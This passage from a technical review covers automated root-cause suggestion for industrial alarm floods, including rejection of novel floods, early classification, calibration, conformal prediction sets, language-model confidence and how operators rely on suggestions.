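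A prompt can also restrict a language model to a fixed list of answers. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026), the prompt for the Tennessee Eastman process presented normal operation and five faults as a complete list, and the model was told to choose one of the six. If one of the simulation's other 15 disturbances had occurred, every permitted answer would have been wrong. A model that answers in free text can at least name a cause that isn't on a list.

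### Rejection by distance

Open-set classification adds the answer "none of the known classes". To give that answer, the program needs a boundary around each class. Researchers call the danger of drawing the boundaries too wide open-space risk, which in simplified form is:

open-space risk = accepted region far from all training examples / whole accepted region

A closed-set classifier assigns every flood to a known class, so the risk of mislabelling a new failure is high. Tighter class boundaries lower this risk but also exclude more floods that belong to a known class.

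The simplest boundary is a distance threshold. The program finds the nearest past flood and rejects the new one if the distance exceeds the threshold. The two similar floods from the offshore plant were 0.38 apart, measured as one minus their Jaccard similarity. A threshold of 0.3 would have rejected this correct match, while 0.5 would have accepted it along with any novel flood that overlapped as much with an old one.

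Some classes are also more scattered than others, so a single threshold does not suit them all. Manca and Fay found that classes of short floods were tighter than classes in which the disturbance had spread in complex ways. If the threshold is wide enough for the scattered classes, a novel flood that lies just outside a tight class is classified as a member of it.

One alternative is to compare a case's distances to the two nearest classes. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026), a study of faulty bearings, describes a program that combines this ratio test with a distance limit. The program rejects a case if d₁/d₂ > 0.3 or d₁ > 3σ, where d₁ and d₂ are the distances to the nearest and second-nearest class and σ is the spread of the nearest class. If d₁ = 5, d₂ = 20 and σ = 0.5, the case passes the ratio test, because 5/20 is 0.25,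 but exceeds the distance limit of 1.5. The ratio test alone would have accepted this case, which is far from every class but closer to one than to the others.

A classifier can have low confidence even when a fault is of a known type. *Understanding the limits of snapshot-based fault diagnosis in distribution networks* (2026) tested rejection, which passes low-confidence cases to a slower method, on simulated faults in three electricity networks. All the faults were of known types, and the classifier was right in 90–97% of cases without rejection. The tenth of cases with the lowest confidence contained 2.1–2.7 times the usual share of high-impedance faults, in which little current flows. Rejection was therefore useful for picking out difficult cases, but the result is no evidence that low confidence would also pick out a type of fault missing from the training data.

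### Rejection limits for each class

Setting a separate limit for each class accounts for the differences in spread. In *Adaptive Unknown Fault Detection and Few-Shot Continual Learning for Condition Monitoring* (2026), a study of ultrasonic welding, the program rejects a new case if it lies more than three standard deviations from the average of every class, using each class's own standard deviation. When the researchers treated a damaged tool as the unknown fault, the program detected all the unknown cases and classified 94% of the known ones correctly. Welding on one machine is much more uniform than a refinery upset, so this result is close to the best that the approach can do.

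Seyed Alinezhad, working with Jun Shang and Tongwen Chen, developed a method of this kind for alarm floods. It trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class, so the probabilities don't have to add up to 1 and can all be low at once. The usual limit for "yes" is 0.5, but a novel flood can exceed that merely by sharing some alarms with a known class. The method therefore estimates a limit from the probabilities that the training floods received for their own class. It treats these as half of a bell curve centred on 1, adds a mirror image to complete the curve, and calculates the standard deviation σ. With a 95% interval, the limit is:

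limit = 1 − 1.96σ

The limit is 0.80 for a tight class with a σ of 0.1 and 0.61 for a more scattered class with a σ of 0.2. A novel flood with a probability of 0.7 would fail the limit for the tight class but pass it for the scattered one.

With this method, nobody has to tune a threshold by hand, but a very scattered class gets a very loose limit. When Manca and Fay tested it, the limit for one class was apparently so loose that a flood with a probability of about 0.1 would have passed.

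Li, Atoui and Li use the largest distances within each cluster instead of the average spread. They fit a curve to those distances and use it to estimate how unusual an even larger distance would be. This avoids assuming that the distances follow a bell curve, but it needs enough examples at the edge of the cluster, and rare faults have few examples.

### Local outlier probability

CASIM, Manca and Fay's method, uses local outlier probability. It compares a new flood's distance from its nearest neighbours with the distances that are normal in that neighbourhood. In simplified form, it starts from a ratio:

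ratio = distance from the new flood to its neighbours / usual distance from those neighbours to their own neighbours

Suppose a new flood is at a distance of 0.30 from its neighbours. If the neighbours are usually 0.25 from theirs, the ratio is 1.2 and the flood fits in well. If they are usually 0.05 from theirs, the ratio is 6 and the flood is probably an outlier. Another formula converts the ratio into a probability, so the program can use the same threshold for tight and scattered classes.

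Small classes have too few neighbours for a fair comparison, so CASIM adds synthetic examples to them, each placed between two real ones. This lowered the average outlier probability for known floods from 0.088 to 0.046 and raised it for novel floods from 0.798 to 0.850.

These distances are between the class probabilities from CASIM's classifier, not between the alarms. If the classifier labels a leaking pipe a controller fault as confidently as it usually labels real ones, the leak will lie among the controller faults and get a low outlier probability. The check can therefore miss novel floods that the classifier confidently mislabels.

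### Results with one class left out

In each round of their test, the class that Manca and Fay had left out of the training data supplied the novel floods. They scored the programs by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (true positive rate + true negative rate) / 2

The true negative rate is the share of novel floods that the program reports as novel. A perfect classifier that never rejects anything scores (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. These were the best results for the four methods with an adjustable threshold:

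| Method | Best balanced accuracy | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CASIM | 0.947 | 0.324 |
| Weighted dissimilarity index | 0.875 | 0.039 |
| Alarm coactivation matrix | 0.770 | 0.392 |
| Exponentially attenuated components | 0.711 | 0.028 |

No method fully separated known floods from novel ones. CASIM came closest, with a median outlier probability of 0.952 for novel floods, but some known floods scored high and some novel ones scored low. The coactivation method was underconfident when two known classes were similar. Its class probabilities add up to 1, so the method splits the probability between them for a flood from either class.

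A plant should expect lower scores than these peak values, because the researchers tried 1,000 thresholds for each method, from 0.001 to 1.000, and used the test results to pick the best one. A plant has to choose its threshold before the novel floods arrive. CASIM is fairly tolerant of a bad choice, with an average of 0.879 across all thresholds. The weighted dissimilarity index is much less tolerant, with an average of about 0.55. It peaked at a threshold of 0.039, and its detection of novel floods fell sharply above 0.052.

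Balanced accuracy also does not show which kind of error a program makes. A program could score 0.947 by naming every known flood correctly and missing 10.6% of the novel ones, or by detecting every novel flood and rejecting 10.6% of the known ones. An operator would see false causes in the first case and only missing suggestions in the second.

The novel floods in this test came from the same simulated plant as the training floods, with the same alarm limits and the same eight disturbances. Because there were 14 classes and only eight disturbances, some left-out classes must have shared a root cause with a class that stayed in the training data. Floods from those classes are hard to reject as novel, but confusing them with the class that shares their cause does less harm. The test included no faulty sensors, plant modifications or falsified data.

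Seyed Alinezhad's method, which needs no threshold tuning, had the lowest peak rates for both known and novel floods in this comparison. Manca and Fay still consider it workable where a plant can't tune a threshold. Seyed Alinezhad's own test was smaller, with five known faults and two new ones from the Tennessee Eastman process. The program trained on 150 known floods and was tested on 50 other known floods and 20 floods from the new faults.

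That study also suggests how a program can help after it has rejected a flood. The method ranks the alarms, giving more weight to those that are early, frequent and rare in the log. In a flood caused by the loss of one feed, a fault absent from the training data, the two low-flow alarms for that feed ranked highest at all ten updates over 13.8 minutes. They initially scored 2.26 and 1.95, compared with 0.31 for the next alarm. An operator told only that the situation was new would still have known where to look. However, this was a single flood, and the lost feed had its own flow meter. If the faulty part has no sensor, the ranking can only highlight the fault's consequences.

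### How the share of novel floods changes the error rate

The reliability of a suggestion depends on both the program and how many floods are novel. Suppose a program names the right class for 95% of known floods, rejects the other 5%, and reports 90% of novel floods as novel.

If 20 of 100 floods are novel, the program names 76 of the 80 known floods correctly and rejects four. It flags 18 of the 20 novel floods and gives the other two a known cause, which is wrong. The operator sees 78 suggestions, of which two (2.6%) are wrong, both of them on novel floods. In general:

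share of wrong suggestions = n(1 − t) / [n(1 − t) + (1 − n)p]

Here n is the share of floods that are novel, t is the true negative rate and p is the true positive rate. The same program gives very different results at plants with different values of n:

| Novel floods per 100 | Right suggestions | Wrong suggestions | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 76 | 2 | 2.6% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 5 | 9.5% |
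| 91 | 8.6 | 9.1 | 52% |

The last row uses the share of floods at the offshore plant that belonged to none of the five selected types.

The example optimistically assumes that the program rejects every known flood it can't classify. If the program misclassified the four difficult floods instead, six of the 82 suggestions in the first row would be wrong, or 7.3%.

A stricter threshold reduces wrong suggestions but also removes some right ones. If it lowered the true positive rate to 85% and raised the true negative rate to 98%, then with 20 novel floods in 100, the operator would see 68 right suggestions and 0.4 wrong ones on average. That is eight fewer right suggestions and 1.6 fewer wrong ones. The stricter threshold is worthwhile if a wrong suggestion can lead to a shutdown and a missing one adds a few minutes of diagnosis. Avoiding wrong suggestions also matters because they occur in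 novel floods, where the operator has no earlier case at the plant to check them against.

### When the plant changes after training

Even a small change can make old floods a poor guide. In the cooling-water example, raising the limit on the low-flow alarm would make it go off before the temperature alarm. The same clogged strainer would eventually trigger the same alarms, but in a different order, so the change would affect a sequence-based method more than a set-based one.

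A trained classifier ignores any alarm added after its training, because it has no weight for that alarm until engineers retrain it. If the plant installs a flow alarm because of a recent pump failure, the classifier will leave out the best evidence of the next pump failure.

Other changes make the stored remedy obsolete without affecting the alarms. If the stored advice for a clogged strainer is to start the standby pump, and the plant has since removed that pump, the program can assign the flood to the right class and still give useless advice. No rejection method detects this, because the flood matches a known class.

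Changes that make known floods look less like their old classes are easier to notice, because the program starts to reject more floods. Engineers can compare the share of rejected floods before and after a modification. However, a low share doesn't prove that the program's suggestions are still correct, because a new pipe connection may allow a new fault to produce the alarms of an old one, and the program will then accept the flood.

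When only alarm limits have changed, engineers can repair much of the training data if the plant has kept its recorded measurements. They can apply the new limits to those measurements to generate the alarms that each past flood would produce today. This doesn't work after a change to the piping or the controllers, because the measurements would now be different. In that case, a training simulator updated to match the plant is probably the best source of new examples.

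The list of classes also has to grow. Barcina-Blanco and colleagues describe open-world learning, in which a system detects unknown cases and later adds them to its classes. At a plant, someone should confirm the cause of a new flood before the system adds it, or a mislabeled flood will become the precedent for the next one. A single example may also be too little to train on.

### Comparing a flood with expected alarms

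Another approach is to learn which alarms belong to a planned operation and highlight all the others. It needs no examples of faults, so in principle a new fault is no harder to handle than an old one. Langstrand, McDonald and Nguyen (2020), in *Report for 2.2.1 Task 5*, tried this on a simulator of a pressurised-water reactor. They collected data from 20 runs, including normal shutdowns and an unintended reactor trip. The program used ten seconds of measurements to predict which alarms should be on, and marked any other active alarm as unexpected.

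The researchers then simulated a small leak of reactor coolant. The program marked 36 of the 105 alarms as unexpected, including only seven of the first 50. Those seven indicated why the reactor had tripped and why emergency cooling water had started to flow. When the researchers simulated a broken steam line during a normal shutdown, the program marked 46 of the new alarms as unexpected. This was correct but less helpful, because the operator would still have had to interpret 46 alarms.

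The program also produced false positives. During a normal cooldown, it marked six of nine further alarms as unexpected, though all nine were expected. Its training data included runs of the same scenario, so it might well make more of these errors during an unfamiliar but harmless operation. It also compares the flood with the wrong list if the wrong plant condition is chosen.

This approach only lists unexpected alarms, so it can't give the operator a false root cause. Its shorter list is probably more useful than the closest old diagnosis when a flood is novel, but a classifier can save the operator more work when the flood is familiar. A system could use both and show the list of unexpected alarms when the classifier rejects a flood.

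### Whether severe accidents are more often novel

Severe accidents are probably more common among novel floods than among familiar ones, because engineers respond to a recurring failure by writing a procedure for it, adding an interlock or replacing the part. The failures that get past these defences are more likely to be rare faults or unusual combinations, which the log is least likely to contain. Li, Atoui and Li point out that historical data usually lack some faults, especially rare ones.

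The gap is widest in nuclear power. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025) notes that operators of new reactors have little experience of accidents, and recommends using a virtual plant to reproduce abnormal behaviour in advance. Simulation can turn many severe accidents into known classes before they happen. But it works only for accidents that somebody has thought to simulate, and a simulator may be least accurate under extreme conditions.

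There is little direct evidence that novel floods are more severe than known ones, and none of the experiments on rejection compared their severity. The Milford Haven explosion and the Shandong shutdown both fit the argument, because each had several causes, but accidents become case studies partly because they are unusual. Some severe accidents repeat well-known failures, and an accident that is new to one plant may be well documented at another.

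Most novel floods must also be minor, even if severe accidents are nearly always novel. At the offshore plant, floods outside the five types occurred more than twice a day, and the plant could hardly have kept running if many of them had been serious.

Manca and Fay's results suggest that severe floods are hard to tell apart. The coactivation method had particular trouble with short floods that contained more than 19 different alarms, especially those that ended in an emergency shutdown, because so many alarms were on together that the floods looked alike. A new fault that trips the whole unit may therefore resemble an old one that did the same, and a program may reject it less often than an ordinary novel flood. Even if the overall true negative rate is 90%, the rate could be much lower for the floods that matter most, so developers should report it separately for novel floods that end in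 a shutdown.

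## How early and how certain a suggestion can be

A suggestion system has to work from an unfinished flood, because the operator needs the cause before an interlock shuts the equipment down. Waiting for more alarms usually improves the suggestion but leaves less time to act on it. *ASAP Hardware Failure-Cause Identification in Microwave Networks using Venn-Abers Predictors* describes the same conflict in radio networks, where a classifier for hardware failures generally becomes more accurate the longer it collects data.

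### Faults that begin with the same alarms

In the cooling-water example, a clogged strainer sets off the temperature alarm, then the pressure alarm two minutes later and the low-flow alarm four minutes after that. A faulty temperature controller could set off the first two alarms at the same times but leave the flow normal. For the first six minutes the two alarm lists would be identical, so no program that uses only alarms could tell the faults apart.

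During those minutes the program can only go by how common each fault is. If 30 of the 40 past floods that began this way were controller faults, its best policy is to answer "controller fault" every time, which is right in 75% of cases. In general:

highest possible accuracy = Σ P(alarms so far) × P(most likely cause | alarms so far)

The sum covers every list of alarms that could have arrived by that time. A better classifier can't exceed this limit, but a program can if it also uses other information, such as the flow trend.

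*When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?* (2021) points out that early classification assumes the start of a record already contains information someone can act on. The paper distinguishes this from cases where a measurement's value alone justifies a warning. If a boiler is rated for 200 pounds per square inch and its pressure reads 180, then 181, then 182, a warning makes sense whatever the shape of the curve. An operator can likewise respond to rising pressure before anyone knows the cause, so a plant doesn't need an early diagnosis of every flood.

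### Giving early alarms more weight

One way to get an answer early is to compare floods mainly by their first alarms. Exponentially attenuated component analysis, which Shang and Chen published in 2019, does this with weights that shrink over time as exp(−λt). According to Manca and Fay, the program counts only the first time each alarm sounds and gives alarms that did not sound a weight of zero. It then finds the past flood with the most similar weights, using an index (a k-d tree) to avoid comparing the new flood with every old one.

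With λ at 0.0667 per minute, the setting for the simulated plant, the weight halves about every ten minutes. An alarm that first sounds after an hour has a weight of 0.02 and can hardly change the answer. This weighting works well for faults with a distinctive beginning. Manca and Fay consider it a limitation when a flood starts like an earlier one and then develops differently.

The method can also give a misleadingly good match during a live flood. These are the weights for the two faults in the example, and for a new flood that has lasted five minutes:

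| Flood | Temperature (0 min) | Pressure (2 min) | Low flow (6 min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller fault, complete | 1 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Clogged strainer, complete | 1 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| New flood after five minutes | 1 | 0.88 | 0 |

The new flood is at a distance of 0 from the controller fault and 0.67 from the clogged strainer. The program would report a perfect match with the controller fault even if the strainer was clogged, because it treats an alarm that has not sounded yet like one that never will. A minute later the low-flow alarm sounds, and the strainer becomes the perfect match instead.

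Seyed Alinezhad combined a modified version of these weights with a Gaussian mixture model, which gives every group of past floods a probability and does not need labelled floods for training. The model treats each group as a bell-shaped cloud:

P(k | x) = wₖfₖ(x) / [w₁f₁(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)]

Here wₖ is the share of past floods in group k, and fₖ(x) is the height of that group's curve at the new flood x. If two groups fit about equally well, they get similar probabilities, whereas a nearest-neighbour search returns only the slightly closer one. Seyed Alinezhad later trained a neural network to predict the fault from the alarms raised so far, allowing for uncertainty about their order.

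### Training on growing windows

The false match in the example comes from comparing part of a new flood with the whole of an old one. Manca and Fay avoid this by training on growing windows, an idea from TEASER, an early-classification method for other kinds of time series. They cut every past flood at 10 minutes, 20 minutes and so on, and trained a separate version of their method, CASIM, for each length. A flood that has lasted 20 minutes goes to the version trained on the first 20 minutes of past floods.

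With windows, the absence of an alarm is also evidence. In the example, the five-minute versions of the two faults are identical, so a program trained on them would choose between the faults by how common each one is. In the eight-minute versions, every strainer flood contains a low-flow alarm and no controller flood does. If eight minutes pass without that alarm, the program can identify the controller as the probable cause.

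Manca and Fay also trained CASIM and the alarm coactivation method on complete floods only, to see what growing windows add. They gave each program the first 10 minutes of a test flood, then the first 20, and so on up to 420 minutes, and measured how often it chose the right known class.

After ten minutes, CASIM, the weighted dissimilarity index, exponentially attenuated components and the coactivation method had median true positive rates of 0.626 to 0.663 when trained on growing windows. Picking one of the 13 known classes at random would give about 0.08. The four methods peaked between 60 and 120 minutes, with CASIM and the attenuated components peaking by about the end of the first hour. The modified bag-of-words method started at 0.204 and was still improving at 420 minutes.

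The two programs trained only on complete floods started lower and caught up with their growing-window versions only after 350 to 380 minutes. Early on, therefore, the choice of training data mattered more than the choice among the better methods.

A rate of about 0.65 may understate how useful the early answers would be. Manca and Fay found that some classes differ only in how the upset escalates later, so a program that answers early cannot tell them apart. Because some classes share a root cause, some of the early errors would probably still have given the operator the right cause.

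### What ten minutes means in a fast flood

The simulated plant raises alarms slowly, so these times do not apply directly to a fast flood. In the 13-minute Shandong upset, a program with ten-minute steps could have made at most one suggestion before the unit shut down, leaving the operators three minutes to use it.

Counting alarms may be more useful than counting minutes. Venkidasalapathy and Kravaris's hidden Markov model needed only about a dozen alarms to reach its high accuracy. At the average rate in Shandong, 12 alarms arrive in two minutes.

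That comparison is too favourable to fast floods, because alarms that arrive together often result from one event. In one of the offshore floods, eight alarms sounded within three seconds. Once a program has received the alarm for a pump trip, the seven alarms that usually accompany it may add little information. To estimate how early a system could help at a particular plant, engineers can replay past floods at their real speed and record how long before the shutdown the system first suggested the right cause. They also need to count how often it suggested a wrong cause before the right one.

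### Suggestions that change as alarms arrive

An early answer often has to change. CASIM chose the right class for roughly 65% of floods after ten minutes and for nearly all of them when it had the complete flood, so its ten-minute answer was wrong and later changed for about a third of floods. This estimate is rough because the rates are medians over many tests and weight small and large classes equally. The number of changes may also be higher, since a program can switch away from the right cause and back.

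A later suggestion can be worse than an earlier one. In one of Alhazmi's simulations, a language model abandoned a correct diagnosis and caused a shutdown. A classifier can also abandon a correct diagnosis if an unrelated alarm arrives from another unit.

Developers can make suggestions steadier by requiring the same answer in several consecutive windows before the operator sees it. With ten-minute windows and three matching answers, the earliest suggestion comes after 30 minutes. They can also keep the current suggestion until another cause leads by a clear margin, for example 0.2 in probability. Suppose the program gives the controller 0.55 and the strainer 0.45, and the next alarm changes these to 0.46 and 0.54. The strainer leads by only 0.08, so the program keeps suggesting the controller. If the low-flow alarm then moves them to 0.10 and 0.90, the program switches to the strainer at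 once.

Both rules prevent some needless switches, but they also keep a wrong suggestion on the screen for longer. A margin is better for fast floods because the suggestion can change as soon as the evidence is strong enough, while a rule that counts windows imposes the same wait however strong the evidence is.

### Why a similarity score is not a probability

The two offshore floods of the same type had a Jaccard similarity of 0.62, a measure of how much their alarm lists overlap. If a screen showed this as "62% match", an operator could easily mistake it for a 62% chance that the causes were the same. How strongly the overlap suggests a shared cause depends on how much unrelated floods at the plant usually overlap.

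Manca and Fay's results for novel floods show how much the two figures can differ. The median distance from a novel flood to the nearest known class, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.119 with the weighted dissimilarity index and 0.075 for the attenuated components. If a supplier subtracted these distances from 1 and displayed the result, a typical novel flood would appear as an 88% or 93% match with a class it did not belong to.

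Other scores have the same problem. Tamascelli and colleagues give each fault points for how well that fault's model predicts the alarms. If one fault has 40 points and another has 30, the first fits better, but the operator cannot tell from the points alone how likely the first fault is.

Turning a score into a probability requires past cases with known causes. The simplest way is to count. If 50 past matches had a similarity between 0.6 and 0.7, and 35 of them turned out to share a cause, the probability for a new match in that range is about 70%. With fewer cases, developers often fit a smooth S-shaped curve instead:

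p = 1 / [1 + exp(γs + δ)]

Here s is the score, and the program fits γ and δ to the past results. CASIM uses this kind of curve for its class probabilities. Manca and Fay acknowledge that other researchers had tested the S shape only for support vector machines, but argue that their own classifier is similar enough for the shape to apply.

### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability that a program assigns to its answer being correct. Calibration is how closely that probability matches how often the program is right. If a well-calibrated program makes 100 suggestions with 80% confidence, about 80 of them are correct. A program is overconfident if only 60 are correct and underconfident if 95 are.

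CASIM appears to have been underconfident on known floods. The median probability for its chosen class was about 0.75, although nearly all of its choices were right. An operator shown these probabilities would have reason to doubt many correct suggestions. Recalibrating on held-out floods could correct this.

A program can also be well calibrated without being accurate. If four causes are equally common, a program that ignores the alarms and gives each cause a 25% probability is perfectly calibrated but useless. A useful program has to give some causes high probabilities and others low ones, and those probabilities have to match how often the causes turn out to be correct.

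Checking calibration takes many floods. Suppose a program gives 20 suggestions with a stated confidence of 90%, and 16 are right instead of the expected 18. A perfectly calibrated program would get 16 or fewer right about 13% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence of overconfidence. The plant should also check calibration separately for each stage of a flood, because a program can be well calibrated after an hour but overconfident after five minutes, when different faults still look alike.

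Di Cicco and colleagues use Venn-Abers predictors, which give a range instead of a single probability. To estimate how likely an answer is to be right, the program adds the new case to its calibration data, first as a right answer and then, separately, as a wrong one. It recalibrates each time and reports both probabilities. A narrow range, such as 0.70 to 0.74, means there are enough similar past cases for a fairly precise estimate, while a wide one, such as 0.45 to 0.85, means there are too few.

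### When to offer no cause

Abstention means the system offers no cause because its evidence is too weak. This differs from reporting a novel flood. In the first five minutes of the cooling-water example, both possible causes are in the log, but the alarms do not strongly favour either. The system can abstain then and answer when the low-flow alarm arrives.

If confidence is well calibrated, developers can set the threshold from the consequences of right and wrong suggestions. Suppose a right suggestion has benefit b, a wrong one has cost c, and p is the probability that the suggestion is right. On average, it is worth showing if:

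p × b > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (b + c)

If a correct suggestion saves five minutes of diagnosis and a wrong one wastes 20, the confidence threshold for showing a suggestion is 20/(20 + 5), or 80%. If a wrong suggestion could lead to a shutdown, the potential loss is much larger and the threshold may be 99%. The threshold can also differ between actions. Wrong advice to look at a flow reading does little harm, so a system might show it at 50% confidence but withhold advice to stop a pump at the same confidence.

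The calculation fails if the confidence figures are wrong. With CASIM's uncorrected probabilities, a threshold of 80% would hide the suggestion in more than half of the known floods, although nearly all of those suggestions were right. An overconfident program would instead show suggestions that it should have withheld.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

A program can show a prediction set, which is a short list of candidate causes, instead of giving one cause or none. Conformal prediction determines how long the list has to be. It works with any classifier that scores each cause, even if the scores are poorly calibrated.

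The developers first hold back some past floods with known causes from the training data. Suppose they hold back 99 and accept that the list of suggested causes may miss the true cause in 10% of floods.

They run the trained classifier on each of the 99 floods and look up the probability it gave to the true cause. The score for each flood is 1 minus that probability, so a high score means the classifier did badly on that flood. For example, if it gave the true cause a probability of 0.10, the score is 0.90.

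Next, they sort the scores from smallest to largest and find the threshold. With n floods and an error target of α, its position in the sorted list is:

position = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

This gives 100 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.80.

When a new flood arrives, the program calculates the same score for every cause on its list and keeps those at or below the threshold:

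| Candidate cause | Probability | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller fault | 0.48 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Clogged strainer | 0.31 | 0.69 | Yes |
| Feed surge | 0.12 | 0.88 | No |
| Pump failure | 0.09 | 0.91 | No |

The operator sees two causes, a controller fault and a clogged strainer. If the classifier had given the controller fault 0.90, the other causes would all have scored at least 0.90, so the list would have contained only the controller fault.

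The method works because of how the scores rank. If the new flood comes from the same source as the 99 past ones, the true cause's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of ranking in the first 90, in which case the set contains the true cause. This requires the floods to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information.

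Melki (2024), in *The Penalized Inverse Probability Measure for Conformal Classification*, states the guarantee formally. If y is the true cause, x is the new flood and C(x) is the prediction set, then:

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

### What the guarantee covers

The 90% guarantee is an average over all floods. If 80% of floods have common causes and the sets contain the true cause in 98% of them, they can still reach 90% overall (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58) while containing it in only 58% of the rare floods, which may well be the dangerous ones.

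It also does not apply separately to short lists. Suppose 40 of 100 floods receive a list with a single cause. The ten floods in which the list misses the true cause could all be among those 40, and one in four single-cause suggestions would then be wrong. In general, the share of single-cause lists that are wrong can be as high as:

α / share of floods with a single-cause list

Showing an operator "90% reliable" beside a single cause would therefore overstate the guarantee. Developers need to measure the error rate for single-cause lists separately.

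The guarantee does not hold for novel floods, whose causes are never on the list. If 20 of 100 floods are novel and the list contains the true cause in 90% of the others, the operator finds it in only 72 of the 100. Sometimes no known cause passes the threshold and the list is empty, which is a useful warning. But the model can also match a novel flood to a known cause with high confidence and produce a short list, so the system needs a separate check for novelty.

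Small logs limit what the method can achieve. The offshore plant had 81 floods of five recurring types in a year. If the developers trained on half of them, about 40 would be left to set the threshold. For a 10% error target, the threshold would be the 37th smallest score. A 1% target would need a 41st score, so the program would have to list every known cause. Developers can get a guarantee for each cause by calibrating each class separately, but a 10% target then requires at least nine held-out floods per class. Some classes in Manca and Fay's simulation had only three floods in total.

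### Prediction sets during a flood

Manca and colleagues applied conformal prediction to online alarm flood classification, in which a flood is classified while it is still unfolding. A threshold calibrated on complete floods doesn't guarantee anything ten minutes into a new one, because the classifier has much less information at that point. The past floods used for calibration have to be cut at ten minutes too, and each window length needs its own threshold.

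Early lists of suggested causes will also be longer. If a program's first choice is right for 65% of floods after ten minutes, it must list two or more causes for at least 25% of floods to include the right cause in 90% of them. The lists should become shorter as further alarms rule out some causes.

Updating the list creates another problem, because the guarantee applies to the list at one moment and the operator sees it at many. In *Blockwise Joint Conformal Prediction for Simultaneous Multi-Component Condition Monitoring of Hydraulic Systems*, Bùi measured how much repeated use weakens the guarantee. The data came from a laboratory test rig whose cooler, valve, pump and accumulator (which stores fluid under pressure) were in varying condition. Bùi grouped the one-minute measurement cycles into 144 blocks of ten, each with a different combination of conditions.

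Bùi calculated a separate 95% set for each of the four parts. All four sets contained the true condition in only 82% of cycles, close to the 81% expected if each had an independent 95% chance of containing it. All four contained it in every one of a block's ten cycles in 50% of blocks with one classifier and 55% with another. Similarly, an operator who watches a list of causes for ten minutes should expect the true cause to drop off the list more often than the stated error rate suggests.

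Calibrating on the worst score in each block fixes this by making the guarantee cover the whole period. With a target of 95%, it raised the shares to 97% and 95%, but it also made the lists longer. One classifier's lists included an average of 104 of the 144 possible combinations of conditions, which is almost no information. The other classifier, a random forest, averaged about 14. Both met the target, so if a supplier reports only how often the list contains the true cause, a buyer can't tell whether the lists are short enough to be useful.

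When Bùi also applied the random forest's threshold to cycles in which the rig had not yet reached a steady state, the share of blocks in which the sets were right throughout fell from 94.6% to 83.0%. A plant in an upset is even less steady, so developers should calibrate on floods rather than on measurements from normal running. This is a single-author preprint about one laboratory rig, and its set sizes can't be used to predict those for alarm floods. But the loss from combining many separate guarantees is mostly arithmetic and should occur elsewhere too.

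Bùi also cites later industrial work, including a 2026 method by Heddoub, Homri and Siadat that calibrates each fault class separately and allows for unknown faults.

Other researchers have tried to keep the error rate near its target when conditions change. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the error setting after every case:

new setting = old setting + γ × (target − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the last set left out the true cause and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.10 and γ at 0.05, a miss lowers the setting from 0.10 to 0.055, which makes the next set larger. A correct set raises it to 0.105. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) shows that the resulting guarantee holds even without conformal prediction, as long as the method's sets are nested, meaning that a 95% set always includes everything in the 90% set.

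This could help after a plant modification, but the program needs the true cause of each flood before it can adjust. Maintenance staff may take weeks to confirm a cause, and some causes are never confirmed. The guarantee also applies to the average over a long series of floods, so a plant could have several misses in a row before the lists become long enough.

### Language models that state their confidence

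When a language model writes "90% confident" beside a diagnosis, it generates that figure the same way as the rest of the answer, so the figure need not match how often the model is right. The probability the model assigns to the answer's tokens is not a good substitute, because it depends on the wording. "Clogged strainer" and "blocked filter in the cooling-water line" describe the same fault, but the model divides its probability between them.

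In Tran and colleagues' study of cloud incidents, when the models did not have the right cause, they still offered a cause in 94% of the answers that the researchers checked by hand. This shows that the models rarely abstained, but measuring calibration would require a stated probability for each answer. A plant has no basis for showing operators a model's stated confidence as a probability until it has compared that confidence with confirmed causes from its own floods.

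Another way to estimate confidence is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If nine of ten answers name the strainer, the model is at least consistent. But if the prompt they share contains a misleading report of an old flood, the model may give the same wrong cause every time, which would make the confidence estimate too high.

Developers can also have the model rate every cause on a fixed list and use the ratings as scores in conformal prediction. The ratings only need to rank likely causes above unlikely ones. If they do that badly, the lists of suggested causes become long, which at least makes the weakness visible. But the model can then no longer name a cause that isn't on the fixed list.

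## When operators follow a suggestion and when they do not

Operators usually have to decide whether to follow a suggestion before anyone knows the true cause. Even when the confidence figures are well calibrated, they can follow a wrong suggestion and cause harm, or ignore a correct one that would have helped.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

A suggestion system's reliability is how often its suggestions are right. Trust is the operator's attitude to the system, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is what the operator does with a suggestion, which researchers measure by recording the operator's actions.

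Operators' reliance on a system does not always match their trust in it. An operator who distrusts the system may still follow its suggestion because an interlock will trip the unit in two minutes, too soon to work out an alternative. Another may trust the system but ignore a suggestion because a colleague in the field has found a broken pump. In experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant in the 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray found that people's use of automatic control depended on how their trust in it compared with their confidence in their own manual control.

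Each suggestion has four possible outcomes:

| | Operator follows it | Operator does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggestion is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Suggestion is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

The overall rate of agreement mixes the two rows. Suppose a system makes 100 suggestions, of which 90 are right, and two operators each follow 90 of the 100:

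| | Right suggestions followed (of 90) | Wrong suggestions followed (of 10) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 90 | 0 | 90% |
| Operator B | 80 | 10 | 90% |

Operator A follows every right suggestion and rejects every wrong one, while operator B follows every wrong suggestion and rejects ten right ones. A plant therefore has to measure separately how many of the right suggestions operators follow and how many of the wrong ones they reject, each as a share. The second share takes much longer to measure because a good system is rarely wrong.

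Both figures also need a comparison with operators who have no suggestions, because an operator who follows a suggestion might have reached the same conclusion, right or wrong, without it. An operator who rejects a wrong suggestion still has to find the true cause.

Sorting decisions into the four outcomes means judging them by how they turned out, which can be unfair to the operator. If a system is right in 95% of floods of a certain type and the operator has no time to check, following its suggestion is reasonable even in the 5% of floods where it is wrong.

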